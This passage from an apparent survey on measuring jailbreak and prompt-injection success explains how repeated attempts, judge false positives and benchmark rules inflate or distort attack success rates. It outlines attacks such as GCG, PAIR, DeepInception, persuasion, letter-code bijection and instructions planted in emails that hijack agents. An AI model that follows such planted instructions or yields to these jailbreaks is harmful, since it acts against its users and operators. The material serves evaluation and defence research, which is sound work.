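| AutoDAN (evolves templates) | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack (adds 20 example exchanges) | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Unmodified request | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource-language attack translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the answers back into English. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers that the scoring model had picked, and 31 only repeated the request in English. Vicuna was probably translating the request instead of answering it. A repeated request contains no refusal phrase, so it passes the keyword check.

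The classifier counted 40 of the 50 answers as successes. Only 19 of the 50 were not repetitions, so at least 21 of the 40 successes were repetitions. The Qwen3 judge passed three requests.

On DeepInception, though, the classifier was stricter than the Qwen3 judge. It passed none of the 150 answers, while the Qwen3 judge passed 56. The classifier may miss harmful content inside a story, or the Qwen3 judge may pass fiction too readily. Deciding between these explanations would require human labels for those answers, which the study doesn't have.

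The keyword check can also be stricter than the Qwen3 judge. With persuasive prompts on Vicuna, it passed 92% of requests while the Qwen3 judge passed all, presumably because some answers complied but also contained a phrase on the list. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a version of this attack scored zero by phrase matching and up to 43% on GPT models with another judge. The Qwen3 result needs some caution because the same model wrote the persuasive prompts.

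Extra answers also seem to raise scores more under a lenient judge. The four attacks with several answers averaged 84% under the keyword check, and the four with one answer averaged 52%. Under the Qwen3 judge, the averages were 25% and 29%. This is only suggestive because the attacks differ in many other ways, but each extra answer is another chance to avoid the phrases on the keyword list.

### The reversal on Vicuna

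In a follow-up on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues limited both rewriting and DeepInception to five answers per request. The Qwen3 judge scored them as follows.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 32% (one answer) | 64% (five searches of up to five revisions) |
| Changed test | 66% (five answers to the same prompt) | 16% (one search of up to five revisions) |

Rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. DeepInception's success rate rose from 32% to 66%, and the only change was that it got five answers per request instead of one. Repetition alone could easily account for this rise. If each answer had the same 32% chance of success on every request, five independent answers would have succeeded on 85% of requests.

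In the rewriting attack, each revision builds on the one before it, so all the prompts in a search come from a single starting point. Cutting five searches to one removed four starting points as well as 20 of the 25 possible answers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Five searches of one revision each would also have stayed within the limit and might have scored quite differently.

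Rewriting's original lead may have come almost entirely from running the search five times. The shorter version succeeded on 16% of requests, so five independent runs of it would together succeed on at most 58%, close to rewriting's original score of 64%.

With 50 requests, the margin of error on the original 32-point lead is roughly 19 points, so the reversal is probably not just due to which requests were chosen. But Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment only once and don't claim statistical significance. They also note that they tested only three small models and never checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting.

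### How harmless answers add up to a success

The number of answers matters even if none of them is harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a share f of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent. As with real successes, the chance that it passes at least one of k harmless answers is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If the judge's false-positive rate f is 1%, the chance of at least one false positive is 39.5% for 50 answers and 63% for 100. A model that never complies therefore has the same success curve under this judge as a model that complies 1% of the time has under a perfect judge.

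Measured false-positive rates are higher than 1%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best judge, JADES, splits each request into sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its panel of judges flags 37.9% of safe answers. The panel's developers accepted this rate to miss fewer hazardous answers, but the panel still misses 16.4% of them.

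| False-positive rate per answer | 5 harmless answers | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (hypothetical) | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 3.9% (JADES, second set) | 18.0% | 32.8% | 98.1% |
| 5.8% (JADES, first set) | 25.8% | 45.0% | 99.7% |
| 37.9% (MLCommons panel) | 90.8% | 99.1% | Over 99.9% |

These are worst cases because a judge often makes the same mistake on similar answers. If it always failed on the same requests, extra answers would add no false successes. The measured rates also come from answers to jailbreaks, which the MLCommons developers describe as harder to judge than answers to unmodified requests.

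When unmodified requests were each sent to Llama 2 100 times, the success rate was 100% by the keyword check, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge, compared with about 42% in one author's informal reading. With that many attempts per request, it would have been enough for about 4% of Llama 2's answers to lack the listed phrases for the keyword check to reach 100%.

The Qwen3 judge's 50% is much closer to the human figure, and the author who read the answers mostly agreed with the successes it marked. But the paper doesn't make clear whether that judge scored all 100 answers or only the one the scoring model picked, so it may have had only one chance per request to make a mistake.

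Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, though they call this a hypothesis.

### Late successes are less trustworthy

When real successes are rare, false positives make up a larger share of the answers a judge flags as harmful. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. If one answer in ten is harmful, 91% of the flagged answers are real successes. If one in a thousand is harmful, only 8% are. An apparent success that first appears after thousands of attempts, on a request that almost never works, is therefore much more likely to be false than one that appears immediately.

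Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming. They had models write program after program until one passed a set of incomplete tests, then checked that program with more thorough tests. The more attempts a problem needed, the more likely the accepted program was to be faulty. When the researchers penalized faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves.

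That limit is less strict for an attacker who can recognise a useful answer, because they can discard a bad one and ask again. A test that stops at the first flagged answer, as the original Best-of-N test did, doesn't allow for these further attempts.

### Two equally safe systems with different scores

Even with one attempt per request, a judge's mistakes can create a difference between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected rate as

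expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true share of requests that succeed, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge passes, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it passes.

In their example, two systems each comply with half of the requests, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. One system nevertheless scores 46% and the other 60%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

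| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers passed (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers passed (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

The judge's accuracy is the same for both systems, so reporting it would not reveal the problem. More attempts can widen the gap. If each request gets five harmless answers and the judge's mistakes are independent, the judge would record a false success on 58% of System A's requests and 83% of System B's.

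This kind of error happens in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave a lower success rate on a Claude Haiku model than on a Claude Sonnet model (24% against 40%), and a ChatGPT judge reversed the order (64% against 36%).

Judge error can also vary with the attack. Nonsense suffixes may provoke rambling answers that judges wrongly pass, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* finds encoded and narrative answers particularly hard to judge. It compares every system with a fixed reference under the same judges, which cancels some of the error, but warns that the error may not cancel evenly.

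A tester who knows the error rates can work backwards from the measured score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula equivalent to

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This returns 50% for both systems in the example. But correcting System A's score with System B's error rates gives 27%, so the tester needs human labels for each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges. If TPR and FPR are ten points apart, a one-point error in the measured rate moves the estimate by ten points.

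For ASR@k, the two rates must apply to the verdict on a whole request, so they change with k. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate per answer can have a 63% false-positive rate per request at k = 100.

### Judges tested on answers already flagged

Whether current judges are good enough depends on which answers they are tested on. Mu's comparison used the StrongREJECT instructions with a newer Qwen model than the one Nguyen and colleagues used, and the model's verdicts matched the human labels on 89.5% of answers in one set and 93.0% in the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four other judges did only slightly better than chance. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, correctly judged as few as 45% of the answers Llama-3.1-8B gave to unmodified requests.

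The two studies tested judges on different kinds of answers. One of Mu's sets included refusals, which are usually easy to recognise, and the other contained only non-refusals, most of them failed attacks. The second study collected human labels only for answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged, so it tested whether other judges could tell that judge's correct flags from its mistakes. This is harder than judging a typical answer, and closer to the task of a final judge when another model has picked the most harmful-looking of 100 answers.

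False positives also changed the ranking of attacks. On Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. This is reasonable when each request has one flagged answer, but it lowers the rate too much when requests have several. If 30% of flagged answers are harmful and the errors are independent, a request with five flagged answers has an 83% chance of having at least one harmful answer.

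The size of the correction is also hard to check. The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply.

A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem, because judges tend to fail on the same answers. One judge was right on 54% of answers overall but on only 17% of those that all the others misjudged.

### Checking the selector, the judge and the successes

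A selector separate from the final judge can keep false positives from accumulating, provided the two make different errors. The judge then scores only one answer per request, so with a 1% false-positive rate it wrongly marks about 1% of harmless selections as harmful, however many answers the selector screened. If the two share weaknesses, the selector will tend to pick harmless answers that the judge misclassifies.

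The scoring model and classifier from the Generation Exploitation study probably share weaknesses, because they had the same kind of training. At least 21 of Vicuna's repeated requests got past both. Chouldechova and colleagues found a small difference between the scoring model's choices and the judge's own. This is therefore good evidence that the two models agree, but weaker evidence that the successes were real.

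Collecting several verdicts from the judge removes only its randomness. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a success only if ten verdicts in a row were "harmful", which lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, because the judge then gave the same verdict every time, whether or not it was correct.

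The rule also rejects some real successes. A judge that recognises a harmful answer 98% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 82% of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues evaluated on only ten requests, so one request could change a rate by ten percentage points. They also found that noise compounded when the same model guided a Best-of-N search and judged its results.

Human review is more reliable, and it is practical if people read only the selected successes. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, which ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each, people would have to read at most 1,200 answers per judge. Readers need written criteria and shouldn't know which attack produced an answer. They should also read a sample of the failures, since checking successes can't reveal harmful answers that the judge missed. If a reader rejects a success, the attack should continue with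 its remaining attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing a judge in the role it will be used for, including any selection it does. A tester could take sets of 100 answers that people have found harmless, run each set through the selector and the judge, and count how many sets the judge marks as successes. This measures the false-positive rate per request directly, without assuming that mistakes are independent. However, it takes a lot of human labelling. For 50 such sets, people would have to read 5,000 answers, not far short of the 6,642 labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

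## What HarmBench and JailbreakBench fix, and how attack settings are reported

Researchers testing a new attack usually rely on an existing benchmark, which supplies the requests, the judge and the rules for running the target model. Two widely used benchmarks for chat models date from early 2024. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, then ran 18 attacks on 33 models under a single set-up. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) began with four attacks, four models and a public leaderboard open to new submissions. Neither benchmark sets a common query limit for attacks.

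| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 510 harmful, of which 110 include an image | 100 harmful, plus 100 harmless ones on the same topics |
| Decoding | Always the most probable token | Temperature 0, which amounts to the same |
| Answer length | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Judge | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B; text matching for copyright requests | Llama 3 70B with written instructions |
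| Several texts for one request | Averaged | Not possible: one text per request |
| Queries and tokens | Absent from the results tables | Averages for some attacks |
| Attack texts | Published | Published, with answers and verdicts |

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both turn off the target model's randomness, so the same text gets the same answer each time. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it hides how much a user could gain by asking again with randomness on, and that gain was large on Llama 2.

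Even with this much fixed, the benchmarks can produce different success rates for the same attack on the same model. GCG succeeded on 34.5% of HarmBench's standard requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, but on only 3% of JailbreakBench's. Chao and colleagues attribute GCG's low scores mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. HarmBench counts any clear attempt to comply, including code with errors, while JailbreakBench's judge requires specific details. JailbreakBench's shorter answers may also contribute to the difference. Mazeika and colleagues found that answer length alone could change success rates by up to 30% when the judge matched phrases.

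### Averaging, any success, or one submitted text

HarmBench scores a request by the share of its texts that work:

score = successful texts / all texts for the request

HarmBench then averages over requests, which gives the ASR@1 of a text picked at random. Suppose an attack produces five texts for every request and exactly one of the five works. HarmBench would score it at 20%, and a test that requires only one of the five to work would score it at 100%. If the attack had to submit one text, it would score 20% by picking at random and 100% by trying all five on the target first and submitting the one that worked.

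This rule probably explains why persuasive prompts, an attack that rewrites each request using five persuasion strategies, did worse than unmodified requests on HarmBench. The attack's success rate averaged 16.7% across the benchmark's text models, compared with 25.5% for unmodified requests. If one successful rewrite out of five had been enough for a request to count as a success, the rate could have been anywhere from 16.7% to 83.5%. Persuasive prompts ranked first under the Qwen3 judge in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of eight attacks, where they had five answers per request.

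In the same table, HarmBench appears to score GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN on only one text per request. Their rates on the 100 copyright requests are whole numbers, whereas every rate for persuasive prompts is a multiple of 0.2%, as expected for an average over 500 texts. PAIR selects the text it submits after seeing the target's answers, so HarmBench compares the best result of a search with the average of five untested rewrites.

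Averaging also penalises variety. A sixth text that works less often than the first five lowers the score, although the attacker loses nothing by writing it. Under an any-success rule, the extra text could not lower the score and might raise it.

JailbreakBench lets the attacker try any number of texts before choosing one to submit. Chao and colleagues don't restrict an attack's settings, but they forbid using the benchmark's own judge during the search. HarmBench has a similar rule and supplies a second classifier for searches to use. The official judge made 26 of the 51 mistakes that this classifier made on human-labelled answers, so a search can still exploit errors that the two share.

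### What the query counts include

JailbreakBench reports the average number of queries beside each success rate, shown here in brackets:

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% (34) | 0% (88) | 71% (30) | 34% (51) |
| GCG | 80% (256,000) | 3% (256,000) | 47% (not counted) | 4% (not counted) |
| Hand-written template | 90% (not counted) | 0% (not counted) | 0% (not counted) | 0% (not counted) |
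| Template with random search | 89% (2) | 90% (25) | 93% (3) | 78% (about 1,000) |

GCG's 256,000 queries come from 500 steps with 512 candidates each. Ehghaghi and colleagues, who count each step as one query, would record the same run as 500 queries. As Chao and colleagues point out, the random search's count of two queries on Vicuna excludes those used to improve its template and find a good starting suffix. For this attack, the table therefore gives the number of queries used to attack one more request after that preparation, much as the query counts for the trained paraphrasers left out training.

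PAIR's figures for GPT-4 also suggest that some searches stopped too soon. PAIR could make up to 90 queries per request, and it failed on 66% of requests. If every failed search had used all 90 queries, the average across all requests would have been at least 59, but it was 51. Some searches probably stopped early because PAIR's own judge classified a response as a success and the benchmark's judge later classified it as a failure.

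JailbreakBench's leaderboard shows only averages, but each published record can include the total number of queries and the number needed to reach the jailbreak, which is nearly enough to draw a success curve. HarmBench's results tables contain only success rates. Its attack texts have been public since late February 2024, and Chao and colleagues corrected an early version of their paper that had said otherwise. Published texts let other researchers rescore an attack with a new judge, but they can quickly become outdated on hosted models. GCG's success on the GPT models fell to about 5% after the JailbreakBench release, probably because of safety patches.

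### Later benchmarks and toolkits

Later studies often use HarmBench's requests without following its rules. Hughes and colleagues counted a success if any of up to 10,000 sampled answers was harmful, and Beyer and colleagues sampled up to 500 answers to a single prompt. A "HarmBench success rate" can therefore mean the share of requests whose single deterministic answer is harmful, or the share that get at least one harmful answer in thousands of random samples.

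*Jailbreak Foundry*, from February 2026, addresses a different problem, which is that benchmarks go out of date. Its AI agents read a paper about an attack and write code for it in 28 minutes on average. The system reproduced 30 attacks and ran them on ten models with the same requests and judge. But it gives each attack the settings from its own paper, so the attacks still differ in how many attempts they make.

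The reproduced success rates were on average only 0.26 points above the published ones, but that average makes the system look more accurate than it is. Individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high, with a typical error of 5.7 points. The procedure also allows revision only for reproductions that score too low. If one falls more than ten points short, an agent revises the code and keeps the new version if it scores at least as well.

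*Jailbreak Foundry* also lists three toolkits, EasyJailbreak, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT, with interchangeable attacks, requests and judges. Shared code makes comparisons easier to run, but as He and colleagues argue, using the same requests and judge doesn't give attackers equal resources.

Their own protocol, from August 2026, does report the success rate at every budget from 1 to 100 target calls, using requests from both 2024 benchmarks. Refusals, blocked answers and warm-up calls count toward the budget, and ten answers returned in one batch count as ten calls. An attack with a fixed list of templates tries each once and succeeds if any works.

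HarmBench's rule is the opposite of that last one. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, has eight templates. A single template succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and at least one of the eight succeeded on 95.5%. HarmBench would average the results across templates, and these two figures imply a score between 12% and 91%.

He and colleagues also report the average number of calls per request, counting a failed request as the full 100. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP averaged fewer calls than random changes to the request (16.2 against 27.4) but had a lower final success rate, so TAP would have looked better if only the averages were compared.

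A common budget still leaves open how an attack should use it. PAIR can run several independent conversations, or streams, and refine its prompt over several rounds in each. Studies have divided its queries in very different ways:

| Study | PAIR's settings | Most target answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | 30 streams of 3 rounds | 90 |
| He and colleagues | 1 stream of 100 rounds | 100 |
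| Maple and colleagues | 1 stream of 3 rounds | 3 |

The first two have almost the same budget, but one starts afresh 30 times and the other keeps revising a single line of attack.

### Reporting a whole family of settings

Maple and colleagues argue that a single setting cannot represent an attack like this. They want papers to list every setting tested, give the success rate of each and add two summary numbers. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting is from the average one:

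VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

It is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds, so it is an ASR@k where k is the number of settings.

They measured both for PAIR and for bijection learning, the attack that teaches the target a letter code:

| Attack | Target | Settings | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
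|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

If a developer blocked only PAIR's best setting on Mistral-7B, other settings would still work, some of them on requests that the best one missed. One objection is that some papers already plot success for each setting. Maple and colleagues reply that readers can't tell from such plots whether two settings succeeded on the same requests. Another objection is that testing every setting costs too much, and they answer that authors need only report the settings they ran.

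The VSM depends heavily on which settings are included. PAIR's nine settings combine three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds. The shorter runs lowered the mean but added nothing to the union, since the three-round settings alone already covered 88% and 93% of requests. With only the three-round settings, the VSM falls from 0.43 to 0.14 on Mistral-7B and from 0.31 to 0.11 on Qwen3-0.6B. Adding settings that are bound to do badly can therefore raise an attack's VSM.

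The effect is larger for bijection learning. Its 36 settings combine six choices of how many letters stay unchanged with six choices of how many worked examples the target sees. In the best setting on Mistral-7B, all 26 letters stay unchanged, so the "code" is plain English. The six plain-English settings averaged 66% and together covered 95% of requests, while the 30 settings that change letters averaged 6%. The VSM of 0.80 is therefore mostly due to the codes rarely working on this model. Among the six plain-English settings, the VSM is only 0.19.

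The model might also have complied with many of the requests behind the 81% without the attack. HarmBench's unmodified requests succeeded 46% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, so the plain request should be the baseline here too. The union's final rise, from 95% to 100%, also needs checking. With every letter changed, the attack succeeded on 17% of requests after one worked example but on none after two or more. One example should teach a code less well than ten, so a person should read those answers before anyone counts them as jailbreaks.

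Maple and colleagues also plot coverage against the number of settings, but they start with the best setting and then add whichever one contributes the most new successes at each step. An attacker wouldn't know that order in advance, so they would usually need more tries to reach the same coverage.

### Do different settings reach different requests?

Maple and colleagues conclude from the unions that PAIR's templates are complementary, with different templates succeeding on different requests. One test is to compare each union with what independent successes would give. After one round on Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, so the prediction is

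1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 0.49

The same calculation for all six cases gives:

| Target | Rounds | Success of each template | Union if independent | Observed union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 49% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 42%, 31%, 47% | 79% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 28%, 31%, 35% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 53%, 56%, 61% | 92% | 88% |
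| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 61%, 64%, 75% | 96% | 93% |

Every observed union is slightly smaller than this prediction, presumably because some requests are easy for all three templates. If the templates succeeded on different requests, the union would be larger than predicted and could reach 60% in the first row. Successes overlap more for bijection learning. On Llama 3.1 8B, independent successes across the 36 settings would have covered 64% of requests, but the actual union was 43%.

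These figures don't rule out specialised templates, because luck can produce the same union. PAIR's attacker model normally samples its rewrites at random, so a second run with the same template produces different prompts and may succeed where the first failed. Here are two hypothetical cases in which every template succeeds on 20% of requests:

| | Three templates, one run each | One template, three runs |
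|---|---|---|
| Luck: every run has a 20% chance on every request | 49% | 49% |
| Specialisation: each template always works on its own randomly chosen fifth of the requests | 49% | 20% |

Only the last column distinguishes the two, and Maple and colleagues have no such data. They limited PAIR to one stream to separate the effect of the templates from that of repeated sampling. This works for comparing one template with another, but taking the union of three templates reintroduces repeated sampling because it amounts to running three streams.

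A control that runs one template three times is missing. Three runs of the best one-round template on Mistral-7B would cover between 24% of requests, if each run succeeded on the same ones, and 56%, if every request had the same chance of success in each run. The three different templates covered 48%, well inside that range. With three rounds, the range is 69% to 97%, and the three templates covered 88%. Adding two more three-round runs on 100 requests would take at most 600 target answers, compared with the 3,600 that bijection learning needed for each model.

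If repetition explains the union, testers can use a single good template and run it more often. If the templates specialise, a test with one template will miss some requests however often testers repeat it.

### Settings chosen on the test requests

When a setting is chosen for its score on the test requests, part of that score is due to luck, as with the best of 77 jailbreak templates. Suppose 36 settings would each succeed on exactly half of all possible requests, and a tester tries each setting on 100 requests. Each score would have a standard deviation of 5 points from chance alone. If the scores varied independently, the highest would average about 61%, but the winning setting would average only 50% on new requests. With three settings, the highest score would average about 54%. The inflation is smaller if the settings tend to succeed on the same requests.

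HarmBench guards against this by setting aside 100 of its 510 requests for development and the other 410 for testing. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on the test requests or on others with the same meaning. They add that an attack is no longer automatic if a researcher adjusts it by hand for each request. JailbreakBench has no such split, and anyone who submits an attack can see all 100 of its harmful requests.

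*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026), a study of how an amateur might choose among known jailbreaks, uses a much larger split. The researchers used 9,036 requests to learn which of 70 jailbreaks worked best on each of 15 models, another 1,004 to tune the learning method and 1,239 for the final test. They removed nine test requests that also appeared in the other two sets. The test requests were more technical on average, so a jailbreak also had to work on a somewhat different mix of requests from the one used to choose it.

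Trying every jailbreak on every training request would take about 630,000 answers per model. Shukla and colleagues instead used a bandit algorithm, which tries one jailbreak per request and gradually favours those that have worked. In one version, learning stops before the test begins. In the other, it continues during the test, but the algorithm is scored on each request before it learns from the result. Neither version uses a request's own result to choose the jailbreak for that request.

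The union is the right measure for an attacker who can try all 36 settings on the request they care about. It needs no separate set of requests, but the 100% for bijection learning on Mistral-7B is a success rate for 36 attempts per request.

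## Repeated attempts in developers' and government tests of current models

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed, including one who tries repeatedly. Tests for this purpose sometimes report success rates for several different numbers of attempts, whereas academic benchmarks usually give one rate for each attack and model.

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this in January 2025 with agents, which are models that use tools such as email and file storage to carry out tasks for a user. An attacker can plant instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of this attack, a form of indirect prompt injection.

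### Twenty-five attempts at the same agent

CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. Each scenario combines a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task hidden in the data, and a hijacking attempt succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. Across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts.

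If every scenario had the same 57% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The 20% that still failed must come from scenarios in which the attack rarely or never works.

Better attacks also raised the success rate substantially. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on this particular model, using some of the user tasks in one workplace and keeping others for the test. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. A tester who only repeated the old attack would have learned little about what a determined attacker could do.

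### Claude Fable 5.1 in four tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives rates by number of attempts for four prompt-injection tests. In all four, classifiers could send requests that looked like hacking or dangerous biology to an older Claude model, as they do for customers. Some tests added probes, which look for planted instructions in what the agent reads, or "auto mode", which combines probes with a filter on risky actions.

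| Test of Fable 5.1 | One attempt | Does the attacker adapt? | Added safeguards | Success per attempt | Scenarios with any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks, 37 scenarios | A run with one of 1,804 attacks from public contests | No | None | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 attempts |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | A run against Shade, an automated attacker | Trained on the same scenarios with earlier Claude models | None | 56.9% | 38 after 200 attempts |
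| | | | Probes | 12.8% | 36 after 200 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | A run against Shade | Optimised on the same scenarios | None | 0.07% | 2 after 200 |
| | | | Probes | 0.07% | 2 after 200 |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | A run with an attack developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | No | None | 2.6% | 10 after 10 |
| | | | Auto mode | 0% | 0 after 10 |

The success rate per attempt ranges from 0% to 57%, depending on the test and the safeguards, so no single figure describes the model's resistance to prompt injection.

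The company Gray Swan also ran the saved-attack test on other models. After 1, 10 and 15 attempts, the attack success rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, and 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5% for Claude Fable 5. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts. Fable 5.1's low rates come from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so a few more successes would have changed them noticeably.

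Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November 2026. Its card also covers prompt injection, according to the section-by-section review in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Older cards used different numbers of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the independence formula gives 38% at ten attempts, which is close to the reported rate, but 99% at 100, which is far too high for the same reason as in the CAISI test.

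Many results are still given as a single rate. According to VentureBeat, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 gave no rates by attempt count. Anthropic's card also omits them in other sections. Anthropic sent Mythos 5.1 each of 61 malicious coding requests ten times and reports only that the model refused 90.3% of the time. The roughly 59 answers in which it did not refuse could all come from six requests or be spread over 59, so the share of requests that succeed at least once in ten tries could be anywhere from 10% to 97%.

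### What probes achieve at one attempt and at 200

In the coding test, the probes cut Fable 5.1's attack success rate per attempt from 56.9% to 12.8%. But they hardly helped against an attacker who got 200 attempts, reducing the number of scenarios with a successful attack only from 38 to 36.

A defender may therefore prefer ASR@k, because one success can be enough to steal a file or install malicious software. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, includes the probability that all k independent trials succeed. If a trial "succeeds" when the agent resists, this probability is 1 − ASR@k, and a tester can calculate it from saved attempts with the earlier ASR@k formula. An agent that resisted nine of ten attempts has an estimated 50% chance of resisting five in a row.

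ASR@1 remains the right measure for some attacks. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the email has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each agent, the attacker can expect one victim, since the expected number of victims is the number of inboxes multiplied by ASR@1. An attacker who wants one specific person's files has to send that person several emails, so the relevant rate is ASR@k.

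The quality of the attacker can matter more than the number of attempts. Gray Swan ran an older and a newer version of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios. These are the results without probes, for models using extended thinking:

| Target | Older attacker, per attempt | Older attacker, scenarios after 200 attempts | Newer attacker, per attempt | Newer attacker, scenarios after 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
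| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |

A single attempt by the newer attacker succeeded against Opus 5 more often (90.9%) than 200 attempts by the older one (27 of 40, or 68%). Opus 5 also looked safer than Fable 5.1 under the older attacker but less safe under the newer one.

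Anthropic considers these conditions unusually favourable to the attacker, who can train on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice the attack.

The figures for Fable 5.1 also combine results from two models. In the newer coding test, the classifiers passed about 64% of its requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. That model therefore failed in roughly 89% of the runs it handled, while Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 attacks it received. Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the others, because the classifiers had sent Opus 4.8 the requests that looked most like hacking.

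### Public competitions

In a competition, people rather than programs decide how often to try and what to change. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one where almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 of the attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded.

The organisers also measured success on a subset of the data with 1, 10 and 100 queries for each kind of violation. The success rate was close to 100% for most models within ten queries. This is much higher than 3.4% partly because each violation needed only one success. The subset probably also left out many of the failed attempts participants made while working out what to try.

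A later competition, which Gray Swan used in building the saved-attack test, focused on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, count 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Anthropic's card, the rate for Opus 4.5 with one attempt is 4.7%, about nine times as high, but the attacks in that test were already known to be strong.

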